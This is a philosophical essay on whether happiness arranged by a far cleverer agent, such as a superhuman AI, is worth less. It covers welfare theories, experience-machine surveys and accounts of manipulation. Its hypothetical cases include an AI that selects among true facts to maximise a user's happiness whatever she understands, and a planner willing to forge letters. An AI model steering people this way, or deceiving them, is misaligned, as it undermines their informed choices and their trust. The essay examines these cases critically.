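# Is it wrong to be made happy by someone much cleverer than you?

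## What the question asks, and the cases that test it

The question is whether happiness is worth less, or something is wrong with how it came about, when its source is an agent far cleverer than the person made happy. This bears on the philosophy of well-being, on debates about manipulation (influence that bypasses a person's judgement) and paternalism (interfering with people's choices for their own good), and, more recently, on the study of AI systems that millions of people talk to.

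Most sources of happiness, such as a sunset, a good novel or a doctor who ends a pain, bother nobody. A harder case involves a hypothetical superhuman AI, which far exceeds people in nearly every mental task, including understanding them. It studies one woman closely and succeeds in making her contented by arranging her work, friendships and evenings. Many people recoil from this, although she feels at least as good as someone enjoying a novel, and for much longer.

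The survey evidence for that recoil is indirect. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 74% of Americans in a Pew Research Center survey accepted a role for AI in weather forecasting and 70% in detecting financial crime, but 66% said AI should not judge whether two people could fall in love. Pew also found that most Americans opposed a role for AI in religion. These answers fit the recoil, but Pew didn't ask about contentment that someone else arranges. Respondents might want AI kept out of matchmaking because they expect bad matches, while the puzzle assumes an AI that is good at the job.

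In this report, the recipient is the person or animal who becomes happy, and the benefactor is the agent who makes the recipient happy, whatever the agent's motive. An advertiser can be a benefactor in this sense.

### Happiness and welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes two uses of the word "happiness". Some writers mean a state of mind. Others mean a life that goes well for the person who leads it, and calling someone happy in that sense is a value judgement. Two people could agree about how Genghis Khan felt and still disagree about whether he had a happy life, because one thinks getting what you want is what counts and the other thinks a life of evildoing is impoverished.

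Happiness here means the state of mind of feeling good and being satisfied with one's life. A person can have one part without the other, as when a depressed artist wholeheartedly affirms her life. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. These definitions are meant to leave open whether happiness and welfare are the same thing, since that has to be settled by argument.

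Not everyone would accept this usage. In *Pleasure and Happiness*, Austin distinguishes feeling happy from being happy, which she compares to being healthy. She holds that to call a man happy is to assess his total condition. He can refute the assessment by denying that he is happy, but he can't establish it by saying that he is, because then a drug that produced euphoria would make him happy. If Austin is right about the word, the woman in the AI's care might feel happy without being happy, and the dispute would be settled by definition. It seems better to grant that she is happy and ask what, if anything, is missing.

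What might be missing depends on what welfare is. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divided theories of welfare into hedonism, desire-fulfilment theories and objective list theories, and most philosophers still use this division.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, illustrates what hedonism implies with an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years investigating a child's disappearance and dies wrongly believing that she has solved the case. For a hedonist, the mistake doesn't reduce her welfare, because her life felt exactly as it would have if she had been right. The standard objection is that hedonism leaves too much out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* offers a choice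 between eighty years of a rich human life and the faintly pleasant life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as you like. If Bentham's measure is correct, the oyster's life would be better if it were long enough, but many people say that no length would make it better. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies whatever experiences a person would most value, raises the same objection. Some hedonists accept that a long enough oyster life would be better, and others distrust the intuition that it wouldn't be. If hedonists are right, a benefactor's cleverness can matter to the recipient's welfare only through its effect on how her life feels.

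Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she ever learns of it. Economists took to this idea because choices reveal desires, while pleasures are private and hard to measure. But if I feel sorry for a sick stranger on a train and want him to recover, my life hardly improves when he does so without my knowing. Parfit therefore considers a version, which he calls the Success Theory, that counts only desires about one's own life. On this version, someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off when other people deceive her, even if she never finds out. By the same reasoning, an AI that quietly runs a woman's life makes her worse off in this respect if she wants to run it herself, but not if she has no such wish.

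Desire theories face a difficulty because a benefactor can supply both a desire and its fulfilment. Parfit imagines a man who says he is about to make your life go better and injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning after that, you wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and he gives you ample supplies. The doses bring no pleasure and only prevent the pain that would come without them. If we add up your fulfilled desires by strength and subtract the frustrated ones, you come out ahead, since the daily cravings outweigh your steady but milder wish to be free of the drug. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible, and he seems right. He proposes counting only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction whether or not he injected you, so the injection does not benefit you. Other theorists count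 only the desires that a fully informed person would have, but they must then answer John Rawls's example of a gifted mathematician who knows all her options and wants most of all to count blades of grass.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Hooker's list contains pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He tests each item by imagining two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it, then asking which life is better for the person living it and why. He thinks autonomy passes because the more autonomous life seems better even when the two lives match in the other four goods. He takes autonomy to require a variety of important options, choices that reflect one's own value judgements, and at least a little reflection on those judgements. If Jack controls Jill's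 choices by controlling what she values, Jill lacks autonomy, however pleased she is. Parfit's examples of things that might be bad for us include being manipulated and being deceived, whether or not we mind. So on a list theory, the way a benefactor makes someone happy can itself lower that person's welfare. The usual objection is that such lists are élitist, because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some theorists answer with a hybrid view, on which the listed items benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them.

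### The argument for indifference

Here is the case for thinking that the cleverness of the benefactor makes no difference:

1. A good novelist or a good doctor does nothing objectionable in making someone happy.
2. The superhuman AI differs from the novelist and the doctor only in being cleverer.
3. A difference in cleverness has no moral weight by itself.
4. So the superhuman AI does nothing objectionable in making someone happy.

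The argument is stronger than it may look. Denying the first premise would mean condemning a great deal of literature and medicine. The third premise is also attractive. Nobody thinks less of a recovery because the surgeon was brilliant, and a genius who lives alone on a mountain has done nothing to the people below. The second premise is the weak one, because of the word "only". Familiar sources of happiness differ from the AI, and from one another, in whether there is an agent, what the agent aims at, and how finely it can steer the recipient.

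Whether an agent is involved changes which reactions make sense. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, points out how much people care about the attitudes that others' actions express. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he was trying to help me or acting out of contempt, but I would feel full resentment only if he acted out of contempt. Similarly, someone who gets something she wants through others' help is "benefited in any case", Strawson writes, but she owes them gratitude only if they meant to benefit her out of goodwill. A sunset has no attitude towards anyone, so it makes no sense to thank or resent it.

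Even harmless benefactors have different aims. A doctor aims at health and a novelist at a good book, and when they succeed, their patients and readers are happier as a result. The AI in the puzzle aims directly at contentment, which doesn't obviously count against it. By Strawson's standard, an AI that arranged a woman's happiness out of real goodwill would deserve more gratitude than a novelist who never thought about her. If a direct aim at happiness is troubling, it is because of what an agent might do to achieve it, and that depends on the agent's power over the recipient.

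The relevant power is the competence gap, which is how far the benefactor exceeds the recipient in predicting and steering what the recipient thinks, wants and does. This differs from a gap in general intelligence, since a mediocre student who is good with people may predict and steer a great mathematician better than the mathematician can predict and steer him. In *Free to Optimize*, an essay on what kinds of help would be good for people, Yudkowsky (2009) observes that humans have little experience of being cared for by someone substantially more intelligent. Parents and children come closest, but parents can't predict the future or manipulate their children in fine detail. A human helper is also unlikely to have used up every connection between action and outcome that the person helped can understand, so some are left for that person to use. Intuitions about kind and clever benefactors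 all come from cases like these, where the gap was modest and the steering clumsy.

A defender of the argument can't repair it just by supposing that the AI has a doctor's goodwill and aims, so that cleverness is the only difference between them, because this repair relies on two meanings of "cleverness". If cleverness means knowing a lot and reasoning well, it is plausible that cleverness alone doesn't matter morally, but false that it is the only difference, since the AI can also steer its recipient in a way no doctor can. If cleverness includes the power to steer, the second premise looks much more plausible, but the third needs a defence that nobody has yet given, because it would now mean that it never matters how completely one agent can control another's thoughts and wants. This doesn't prove that the AI's gift is objectionable, but it removes one quick reason for thinking it harmless.

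### Eight cases

The table rates eight sources of happiness on the three features. The ratings are rough and assume a typical case of each source, such as a good doctor or an ordinary advertiser.

| Source of happiness | Is there an agent? | What does it aim at? | How finely can it steer the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sunset | No | Nothing | Not at all |
| A novelist | Yes | A good book, and readers for it | Coarsely: every reader gets the same words and can stop reading |
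| A doctor | Yes | The patient's health | Strongly over the body, weakly over what the patient wants |
| The parent of a small child | Yes | The child's good, now and as an adult | Strongly but clumsily, and less each year |
| An advertiser | Yes | A sale | Weakly over any one person, more reliably over a crowd |
| The owner of a contented dog | Yes | The dog's contentment, and its company | Almost completely over its surroundings, for life |
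| A chatbot tuned to please | Disputed | The user's approval, by its makers' design | Finely within a conversation, less outside it |
| A superhuman AI that arranges a life | Yes | The recipient's contentment | Finely, and in every part of life |

Comparing the AI with the sunset is a poor test because all three features change at once. Closer pairs are more useful. The novelist and the advertiser both address many strangers at once, and neither can steer anyone very precisely, so if the advertiser seems more suspect, the reason is probably the aim. The parent and the AI may both want the best for someone who can't keep up with them. They differ mainly in how precisely they can steer that person, and the parent also expects the gap to close.

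The dog is an awkward case because its owner decides what it eats, where it sleeps, when it goes out and whether it breeds, yet few people see a wrong in its contentment. If a similar arrangement is fine for a dog and bad for a woman, then something about the recipient must matter too. Philosophers disagree about whether the same account of welfare applies to both. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being describes the most common view as invariabilism, on which one account fits every creature whose life can go well or badly. Others defend separate accounts for humans and other animals, or for adults and children. An invariabilist can still say that a woman has capacities for achievement and knowledge that a dog lacks, so the same treatment deprives her of more, but can't dismiss the dog's case on the grounds that a different account of welfare applies to dogs.

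### Where an objection could lie

Someone who objects to the AI's gift may be making any of three complaints, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

One complaint is that the happiness is worth less to the recipient. This is a claim about her welfare, so whether it is true depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist must reject it when the feelings are the same. For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what the recipient wants besides feeling good. An objective list theorist can accept the complaint even if feeling good is all the recipient wants.

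Another is that the benefactor acts wrongly, or stands in a bad relation to the recipient. A hedonist can say this too, since no theory of welfare settles by itself how people may treat one another. Strawson offers one version of this view when he contrasts ordinary involvement with another person and the "objective attitude", in which one sees the other as something to manage, handle, cure or train. Someone who takes the objective attitude can feel pity and even some kinds of love, but can at most pretend to reason with the other person. People take this attitude toward the very young and the deranged, and sometimes, for relief or out of curiosity, toward normal adults. Strawson thought that, being human, they can't keep it up for long with normal adults. A superhuman AI would have no such limit, so it might see the woman in its care that way all the time, even if it were very fond of her.

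The remaining complaint concerns evidence. Happiness ordinarily serves as a measurable proxy for welfare, but it is an imperfect one even when nobody interferes with it. The encyclopedia's entry on happiness describes two imaginary countries. People in one report high satisfaction because they would settle for anything short of agony. People in the other are dissatisfied because they expect a great deal from life, yet their country may well be doing better by its own people's standards. Likewise, a cancer patient may be more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis, because he has come to value fortitude and gratitude, and still believe that he is worse off. In neither example has anyone deliberately lowered the standard by which people judge their lives. A benefactor who was sufficiently more competent than the recipient could do so, and the recipient's sincere report that all is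 well would then be weak evidence of welfare.

Happiness can be worth having even when the person who caused it acted wrongly. Suppose a swindler flatters a lonely widower into paying for dancing lessons, and the widower makes several real friends there. The swindler treated him badly, but his new happiness is worth having, and his friends are good evidence that his life has improved.

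## Whether the source of happiness changes what it is worth

The widower's new friends like him. A second widower might be just as happy with his dancing lessons, but his friends find him dull and come only because the swindler pays them. He never finds out. If the first widower is better off, something besides happiness counts towards welfare, and we need to know what it is before we can say whether happiness is worth less when it comes from someone much cleverer.

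### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once in the tank you wouldn't know you were there. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, and that this shows something matters to us besides experience. Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, observes that the passage may be the most widely discussed part of Nozick's book, though it is only four paragraphs long and looks like a digression.

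Philosophers usually treat it as an argument against hedonism, which runs roughly like this:

1. If hedonism is true, nothing affects how good a life is for the person living it except how it feels from the inside.
2. A life in the machine can feel at least as good as a life outside it.
3. So if hedonism is true, people who plug in need be no worse off than they would have been outside.
4. But they would be worse off, however good it felt.
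5. So hedonism is false.

Hedonists accept the first premise and the story guarantees the second, so the argument depends on the fourth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that we can't establish this premise just by showing that most people prefer reality. Most people value wealth too, but it doesn't follow that someone who cares nothing for money is making a mistake. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. People turn the machine down although they would feel wonderful inside it, and on this view the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them in itself.

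Nozick thought we would refuse the machine partly because we want to do certain things, not merely seem to do them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, he argued, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. He added that the machine limits us to a world no deeper than people can build. He then imagined better machines, including one that would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He was most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us, which is partly a worry about achievement.

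In a second version, from 1989, "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" supply the machines, so that nobody has to stay outside to look after other people. These beings are presumably much cleverer than we are, and they wish us well, so they are much like the superhuman AI. But Nozick's complaint isn't about them, since it would apply equally to a machine that an incompetent inventor had built by accident.

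Hedonists reply that the refusals have other explanations. People may doubt that the machine would work, even though it does in the story. They may be unwilling to abandon their families, or horrified by the tank. Or they may be showing status quo bias, an irrational preference for what they already have. If so, their refusals are not evidence about whether reality is good for us. Silverstein went further in 2000 and argued that even our wish for contact with reality ultimately comes from our desire for pleasure. But as the encyclopedia article points out, people who refuse the machine knowingly pass up pleasure, so Silverstein has to assume that an unconscious desire for pleasure moves them, which nobody has shown.

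### What people choose

Researchers have tested the other explanations. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, looked for status quo bias by reversing the story. He told students that they had been living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to unplug. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when they were told nothing about their real lives, 13% when a maximum-security prison awaited them, and 50% when they would wake as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, virtual or not, so their reluctance to enter Nozick's machine is no evidence that they value reality.

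That conclusion rests on only 24 students per version, and the gap between 54% and 50% amounts to one student. The design also has a problem, which Rowland (2017) discusses in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. If people prefer to keep what they have, a story in which they are already in the machine biases them towards staying, so De Brigard reversed the bias without removing it.

Weijers (2014) tried to remove status quo bias from the thought experiment. He first gave Nozick's original story to 79 people, and 16% said they would plug into the machine. About a third of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9% of them complained that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a hedonistic reason to refuse. Weijers then rewrote the story in stages, which he sets out in *Experience Machine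 Experiments* (2018). Cutting the distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, instead of what the reader would do, added 12 more. The last 12 came from saying that the stranger, Boris, had already spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, so that neither was the status quo. By then about 55% of 82 people thought Boris should choose the machine. Only the last step deals with status quo bias alone, and it accounts for 12 of the 40 points, so mistrust of the machine and similar distractions seem to have contributed at least as much to the original refusals.

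Weijers claimed only that his final version neither refutes hedonism nor supports it. That seems right, since his machine also offered Boris a "vastly more enjoyable" life. Someone who thinks reality is good for us, but that a great deal of pleasure can outweigh it, would send Boris into the machine too. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, long and safe, and asked 81 people recruited online which would be better for Boris himself. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all. Participants couldn't choose "it makes no difference", which a convinced hedonist might consider the right answer, but they also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said anything like that.

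Rowland's result is a problem for hedonists, but it doesn't show that reality matters much, because even a tiny preference for reality would settle a choice between two otherwise equal lives. Together, Rowland's and Weijers's results suggest that most people think contact with reality makes a life better, but that many would give it up for enough pleasure.

Two later sets of experiments varied what people would lose. In 2018 Hindriks and Douven compared a short version of the machine, which 71% of participants refused, with two pills that left people more in touch with the world. According to BBC's *Experience machines* (2024), 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences and 89% would take one that improved their functioning. Hindriks thought this fitted Nozick's view quite well. The results do fit it, but a pill is also far less alarming than a tank, and better functioning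 helps people get almost anything else they want.

Weijers suspected that people reject life in a machine because they dread losing each other. In his 2018 survey, 42% of 140 Americans said they should accept a permanent place in a machine that served only one person. He then told 101 others that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever the respondents chose. Of this second group, 68% said they should plug in, even though the people they met inside would be simulations. So perhaps a quarter of respondents objected to the machine because it would cut them off from particular people.

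Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence that philosophers' answers are no more reliable than lay people's, even though philosophers know how thought experiments work. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of lay people misread the story or added details to it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the possible explanations for the refusals, and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find meaning and fulfilment there. Their experience is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other people in Second Life are real.

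### Happiness that rests on a mistake

The case against hedonism doesn't depend on the experience machine. Nozick also describes a man who takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children, and never learns that the critics only pretend to admire him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few of us would wish such a life on our own children. Neither mistrust of technology nor status quo bias can explain this reaction. People can react similarly even when no one is cruel. Hooker's amateur sleuth has nobody cruel around her and dies wrongly believing that she has solved her case, and many people think her life went less well than she believed. Nozick's diagnosis is that the man wants these things to be true and takes pleasure in them because he thinks they are, not "merely in thinking" that they are.

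Someone who agrees with this can still hold that welfare is a kind of happiness, as Wayne Sumner did in *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996). He started from satisfaction with one's life. As Hooker remarks, a person can have this while deluded about nearly everything except whether she is satisfied. Sumner therefore counted such satisfaction as welfare only when it is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. It is informed if learning the truth wouldn't change how the person feels about her life, given what she cares about, even if some of her beliefs are false. The second widower is doing as well as he feels if he would laugh on hearing that his friends were on a payroll and go on dancing as happily as before, but not if he would be crushed. Satisfaction is autonomous, roughly, if the standards by which a person judges her life are her own and haven't come from indoctrination or manipulation.

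Fred Feldman stayed closer to hedonism in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). He took the pleasures that matter for welfare to be attitudes: one is pleased *that* something is so. This makes it possible to ask of any pleasure whether the thing it is about is true, and one of the theories that he works out in the book gives less weight to pleasures whose objects are false. In the simplest version,

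value of a pleasure = intensity × duration × *t*,

where *t* is 1 if the object is true and some smaller number if it is false. Suppose, just to illustrate, that *t* is 0.1 for false pleasures. Each widower gets 100 units of pleasure from his evenings, 40 from the dancing and 60 from having friends. The first man's evenings are worth 100 to him. The second man's are worth 40 + 6 = 46, because he is right about the dancing and wrong about the friends.

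The two accounts differ about people who wouldn't mind being wrong. Sumner lets the widower decide how much the truth matters, while on Feldman's truth-adjusted theory he loses the 54 units even if he would have laughed at the truth. Sumner's answer seems better for trivial mistakes. If a man enjoys a watch he wrongly believes was his grandfather's, it would be strange to insist that he is worse off when he wouldn't care. Feldman's seems better for someone whose friends all despise him, even if he would have got over finding out. A strict hedonist will object that on either account two lives that feel exactly alike can differ in welfare, but most of Rowland's participants believed that they can. Neither the accounts nor the surveys establish how large the discount should be, though for many people a large gain in pleasure evidently outweighs it.

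### The same news by three routes

So far the problem has been falsehood. Deceivers are often cleverer than the people they deceive, so it is easy to confuse falsehood with cleverness. To separate them, we need a case in which everything the person is happy about is true.

Marta has had no news of her brother for thirty years. He is alive and well, and he would love to see her. In one version, she learns this by luck, when the man next to her on a train is her brother's neighbour. In another, an old friend spends a year of weekends writing to registry offices until she finds him. In the third, a superhuman AI that plans for Marta's happiness works out that nothing else would please her so much. It finds him in an afternoon and tells her on the evening when the news will delight her most. In all three versions, her brother's wish to see her is his own, and Marta knows how the news reached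 her and is equally happy.

| Theory of welfare | Is the second widower worse off than the first? | Is Marta worse off with the planner than with luck? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | No |
| Desire theory, counting desires about one's own life | Yes, if he wants real friends | Only if she wants not to be steered |
| Objective list theory | Yes, he lacks friendship and is wrong about something important | Not unless the planner's methods add something bad, such as manipulation |
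| Sumner's authentic happiness | Yes, if the truth would upset him | Not if her standards are her own |
| Feldman's truth-adjusted pleasure | Yes | No |

On four of the five views, the widower can be worse off because he is mistaken, but none of them implies that Marta is worse off because the planner is clever. Her brother is alive whoever found him, so on Feldman's theory her pleasure keeps its full value. On an objective list theory, she gains the same brother and the same knowledge however he was found.

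The friend's version may well be the best of the three, because Marta also learns that someone cared enough to give up a year of weekends for her. But this shouldn't count against the planner, since the man on the train didn't give up any weekends either, and nobody thinks that luck made the news worth less. People who feel that the AI's gift is worth less may be comparing it with a friend's gift, when it would be fairer to compare it with a stroke of luck.

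The case is less clear if Marta doesn't know about the planner. She might put the news down to chance or fate, and be delighted that fate has been kind to her. That part of her delight would rest on a mistake, so it would count for less under Feldman's theory. Sumner's test depends on how she would feel if she found out. If she would say "how thoughtful" and pack for the journey, she has lost nothing. If she would feel that someone had been handling her, her happiness wasn't fully informed.

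Nozick's view gives a further reason to hesitate. He valued an actual connection with reality over merely having true beliefs. He also thought that knowing something involves tracking the facts, which means, roughly, that you wouldn't believe it if it were false. Suppose that the planner cares only about Marta's happiness, and that if her brother had died, it would have told her he was alive and forged his letters. Her belief that he is alive is true, but she would have held it even if he were dead. If Nozick is right about knowledge, she doesn't know that her brother is alive. If important knowledge is also one of the good things in life, she has less than the neighbour on the train would have given her. But here the damage comes from the planner's willingness to lie. A fond but not very clever aunt who would have told the same lie does just as much harm to Marta's knowledge, provided that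 Marta would have believed her.

The clearest exception in the table is the recipient who doesn't want to be steered. If Marta has always wanted her life to run without anyone managing it, then on Parfit's Success Theory even a secret planner leaves her worse off in that respect, though it also fulfils her wish to find her brother. What Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about what a person can notice in her own experience, so on that view a secret planner does not make her worse off. On both views, any loss depends on what Marta wants, and a benefactor who could change what she wants could remove it. Objective list theorists instead hold, in Parfit's example, that people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them. Nozick similarly says that we desire contact with reality because it is important, so the loss would remain if the desire went away.

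Yudkowsky's view goes further than any in the table. He argues that happiness can't be the only thing worth caring about, and says he would refuse a pill that supplied the joy of scientific discovery, even if it gave more joy than a real discovery. He thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and somebody to enjoy it. Nozick makes the same point, but Yudkowsky also holds that a hidden puppet master can change how he values an otherwise identical outcome, even if the people in it could never tell. If he is right, the planner might make Marta's reunion less valuable although everything she believes about it is true. But he is judging how well humanity has done with its future. One can agree that a future without puppet masters is better while denying that Marta's own life goes any worse for her because a planner found her brother. To show that it does, we would also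 have to show that steering is bad for the person steered. That is an objection to manipulation and control, and it applies to clumsy benefactors as well as clever ones.

### Partners made to please

Some goods consist in a relation to someone else, and then it matters a great deal who or what that other party is. Yudkowsky's *Interpersonal Entanglement* is about romantic partners that feel nothing and exist to suit one person's tastes, in effect convincing puppets. He objects that love may be the most complicated thing people do, because each person has to deal with another mind and sympathy tangles the two together, so that one winces when the other does. Attaching the pleasure of romance to something simpler makes human life simpler too. He also imagines men and women retreating to partners built for them and no longer having anything to do with each other. He finds this sad, but admits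 he can't show that people who don't share his wish for humankind to stay together ought to share it.

An artificial lover seems to lack feeling more than complexity. One reader of the essay objected that a well-designed partner needn't be easy. A chess program feels nothing and still gives a strong player a harder game than most people can. An artificial lover could be just as demanding, with moods, secrets and opinions of its own, but like a puppet, it could only act as if it loved someone. In *This Endless Space*, an essay on the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system called Samantha, Jollimore writes that he wants his lover to love him back, to be glad when they meet again after time apart, and to feel a little sad when something bad happens to him.

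If the puppet's owner believes that it loves him, he is in the second widower's position, and the accounts of false happiness already cover him. But suppose he knows that it feels nothing and is happy with it anyway. A hedonist will say that he is doing fine, and so will a desire theorist if the owner doesn't want to be loved in return. An objective list theorist who counts mutual love as a good will say that he lacks it, because the puppet can't love him back. This loss depends on the source of his happiness, even though he has no false beliefs about it.

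This objection still doesn't depend on how clever the source is, since a rag doll can't love anyone either. If a superhuman AI did have feelings, and was really glad when its partner came home, it would supply what the puppet can't, and it would understand its partner better than any human lover. Jollimore also wants a lover to be emotionally vulnerable, and an AI might fall short here if its partner could never hurt it. A very placid human husband would fall short in the same way. A being with feelings that was designed to adore one customer raises a different worry, about what its maker has done to it, and Yudkowsky sets that case aside as calling for objections of another kind.

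So we should ask whether what the recipient is happy about is true before we ask how clever the benefactor is. The question hardly arises for some pleasures, such as a warm bath, where the warmth that pleases us is really there. But most of what makes people happy about their lives concerns where they really stand with other people. The woman in the AI's care may be happy because her colleagues respect her work and her friends like her company. If the AI found her a job that she is good at and introduced her to people who were sure to like her, then the respect and affection are real. If it tells her colleagues and friends what to say, she is no better off than the second widower, and the same would be true if a much stupider benefactor were telling them.

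## When pleasing someone is manipulating them

A person can have good reason to object to how she was made happy, even if everything she is happy about is true. For example, an aunt might want her niece to marry a kind but dull neighbour. She tells no lies, but for a year she sighs over wedding photographs and reminds her niece how old she is. When the neighbour proposes, the niece is delighted, and he really does love her. Most people would still say that the aunt had manipulated her.

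Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative, and from rational persuasion, which gives her reasons, but they disagree about what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something but has failed to convince her that she should. He might instead charm her, nag her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgement. People call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what nagging and exaggeration have in common.

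To help with the puzzle about the AI, a good account of manipulation should also separate worrying ways of pleasing people from harmless ones. A useful test is to compare an advertiser who sells perfume using a film of a couple in love on a yacht to a novelist who makes her readers weep over the death of a child.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, where the target isn't aware of how she is being influenced and couldn't easily become aware of it. But viewers of the film know that somebody wants to sell perfume, and readers of a novel expect the writer to work on their feelings. If knowing this is enough to make the influence open, neither the advertiser nor the novelist manipulates anyone. If people must also understand the method, both do, since few readers notice how the early chapters made them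 fond of the child. The account also doesn't count Irving's nagging as manipulation, because Tonya can hardly fail to notice it. Cohen (2018) adds in *Manipulation and Deception* that people sometimes cooperate when others openly manipulate their emotions.

Many researchers who study AI include concealment in their definitions of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. By that definition, an AI that told people it aimed to make them happy couldn't manipulate them in pursuing that aim, which seems too generous to the AI. Covertness is probably at best a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation, which is how *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it.

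Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages as popularly imagined, but not the film, the novel or anything on Irving's list. A looser reading covers any influence that works by something other than reasons, which is far too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of dressing up for an interview and of graphic pictures that show the dangers of smoking but add no new information.

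Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice at hand. This account separates the two cases better. The film encourages a desire out of proportion to anything perfume can do, whereas grief suits the death of a child, and readers know that this child is invented. A novelist who left her readers afraid of a real minority would count as a manipulator. Nagging is still a problem for the account, because it needn't produce any false belief or unsuitable feeling. In 2025 Noggle therefore redefined manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and he counted giving in against one's better judgement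 as a mistake.

Michael Klenk looks at the influencer instead. He holds that a manipulator uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for the target to think, feel or act as the manipulator wishes. The advertiser fits this description if he would just as readily have used anything else that sold as much perfume. Most novelists don't, because they want readers to grieve over something worth grieving over. But a novelist who kills the child because making readers cry sells books is a manipulator on this account, and reviewers do call such books manipulative.

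Klenk's account has another advantage when the influencer is a machine. As *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) observes, accounts that treat manipulation as trickery focus on intentions, which most people think AI systems lack. But a system can be careless without intending to mislead anyone. We would still need to know what taking care means for a machine, but we could look for it in how the machine chooses what to say.

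### Six true facts about a job

Ines has a job offer and asks an AI that knows her very well to tell her about it. The AI knows six relevant facts. The job pays a fifth more than her current one, the office is near her sister's flat, and the manager is kind. But the commute takes fifty minutes, three people left the team last year, and funding for the post ends in two years. The AI may send Ines any of these facts in any order, and it never says anything false.

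There are 6 messages that contain one fact. There are 6 × 5 = 30 that contain two, because the order counts, and so on up to the messages that contain all six:

6 + 30 + 120 + 360 + 720 + 720 = 1,956.

With ten facts there would be nearly ten million possible messages. The AI predicts how Ines would feel after reading each one and sends the one that would leave her happiest.

A human friend could try this too, but he would compare three or four messages at most and would often misjudge her. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that rough equality of intellect limits such behaviour among humans. People learn to discount what advertisers say, and it is much easier to cheat someone out of her savings with plain lies than with well-chosen truths, though a far more capable speaker might need only the truths. Tarsney doesn't think that cleverness makes anyone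 irresistible, noting that Plato couldn't persuade the Syracusans to adopt the constitution in his *Republic* and that Einstein couldn't persuade the world to abolish nuclear weapons. But neither man was especially good at predicting and steering other people, which is what the competence gap measures, so the examples are less reassuring than they look. Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems persuade people, but no existing system can foresee the effect of every sentence.

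Whether the AI manipulates Ines depends on the account of manipulation, and partly on which message ranks highest. That message might be short and mention only the pay, the sister and the manager, or it might contain all six facts, with the drawbacks in the middle and the sister at the end.

| Account | Is the short message manipulation? | Is the full message manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless Ines knows how the AI chooses | Yes, unless Ines knows how the AI chooses |
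| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No, she thinks the facts over | No, she thinks the facts over |
| Bypassing reason, taken loosely | Only if the order sways her | Only if the order sways her |
| Faulty mental states | Yes, if she now thinks the job is safer than it is | Only if she overlooks or underrates the drawbacks |
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes |

The loose version of bypassing reason wrongly places the fault in the order of the facts rather than in the missing ones, although the end of the funding matters far more to Ines than what she reads last. Noggle's account places the fault correctly and also allows for tact. Suppose Ines would read all six facts carefully and understand them equally well in any order, but would sleep better if the message ended with her sister. Putting the sister last seems no worse than a doctor choosing a gentle way to give a diagnosis.

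Klenk's account seems harsher, but its verdict depends on how the AI chose the message. One AI might first rule out every message that would leave Ines with a poor grasp of the offer, then choose the most cheering of the rest. Its choice depends on whether she sees her reasons, so it is being tactful. Another might search all 1,956 messages for the one that makes her happiest, whatever she ends up understanding. That AI is manipulating her, even if both send the same words.

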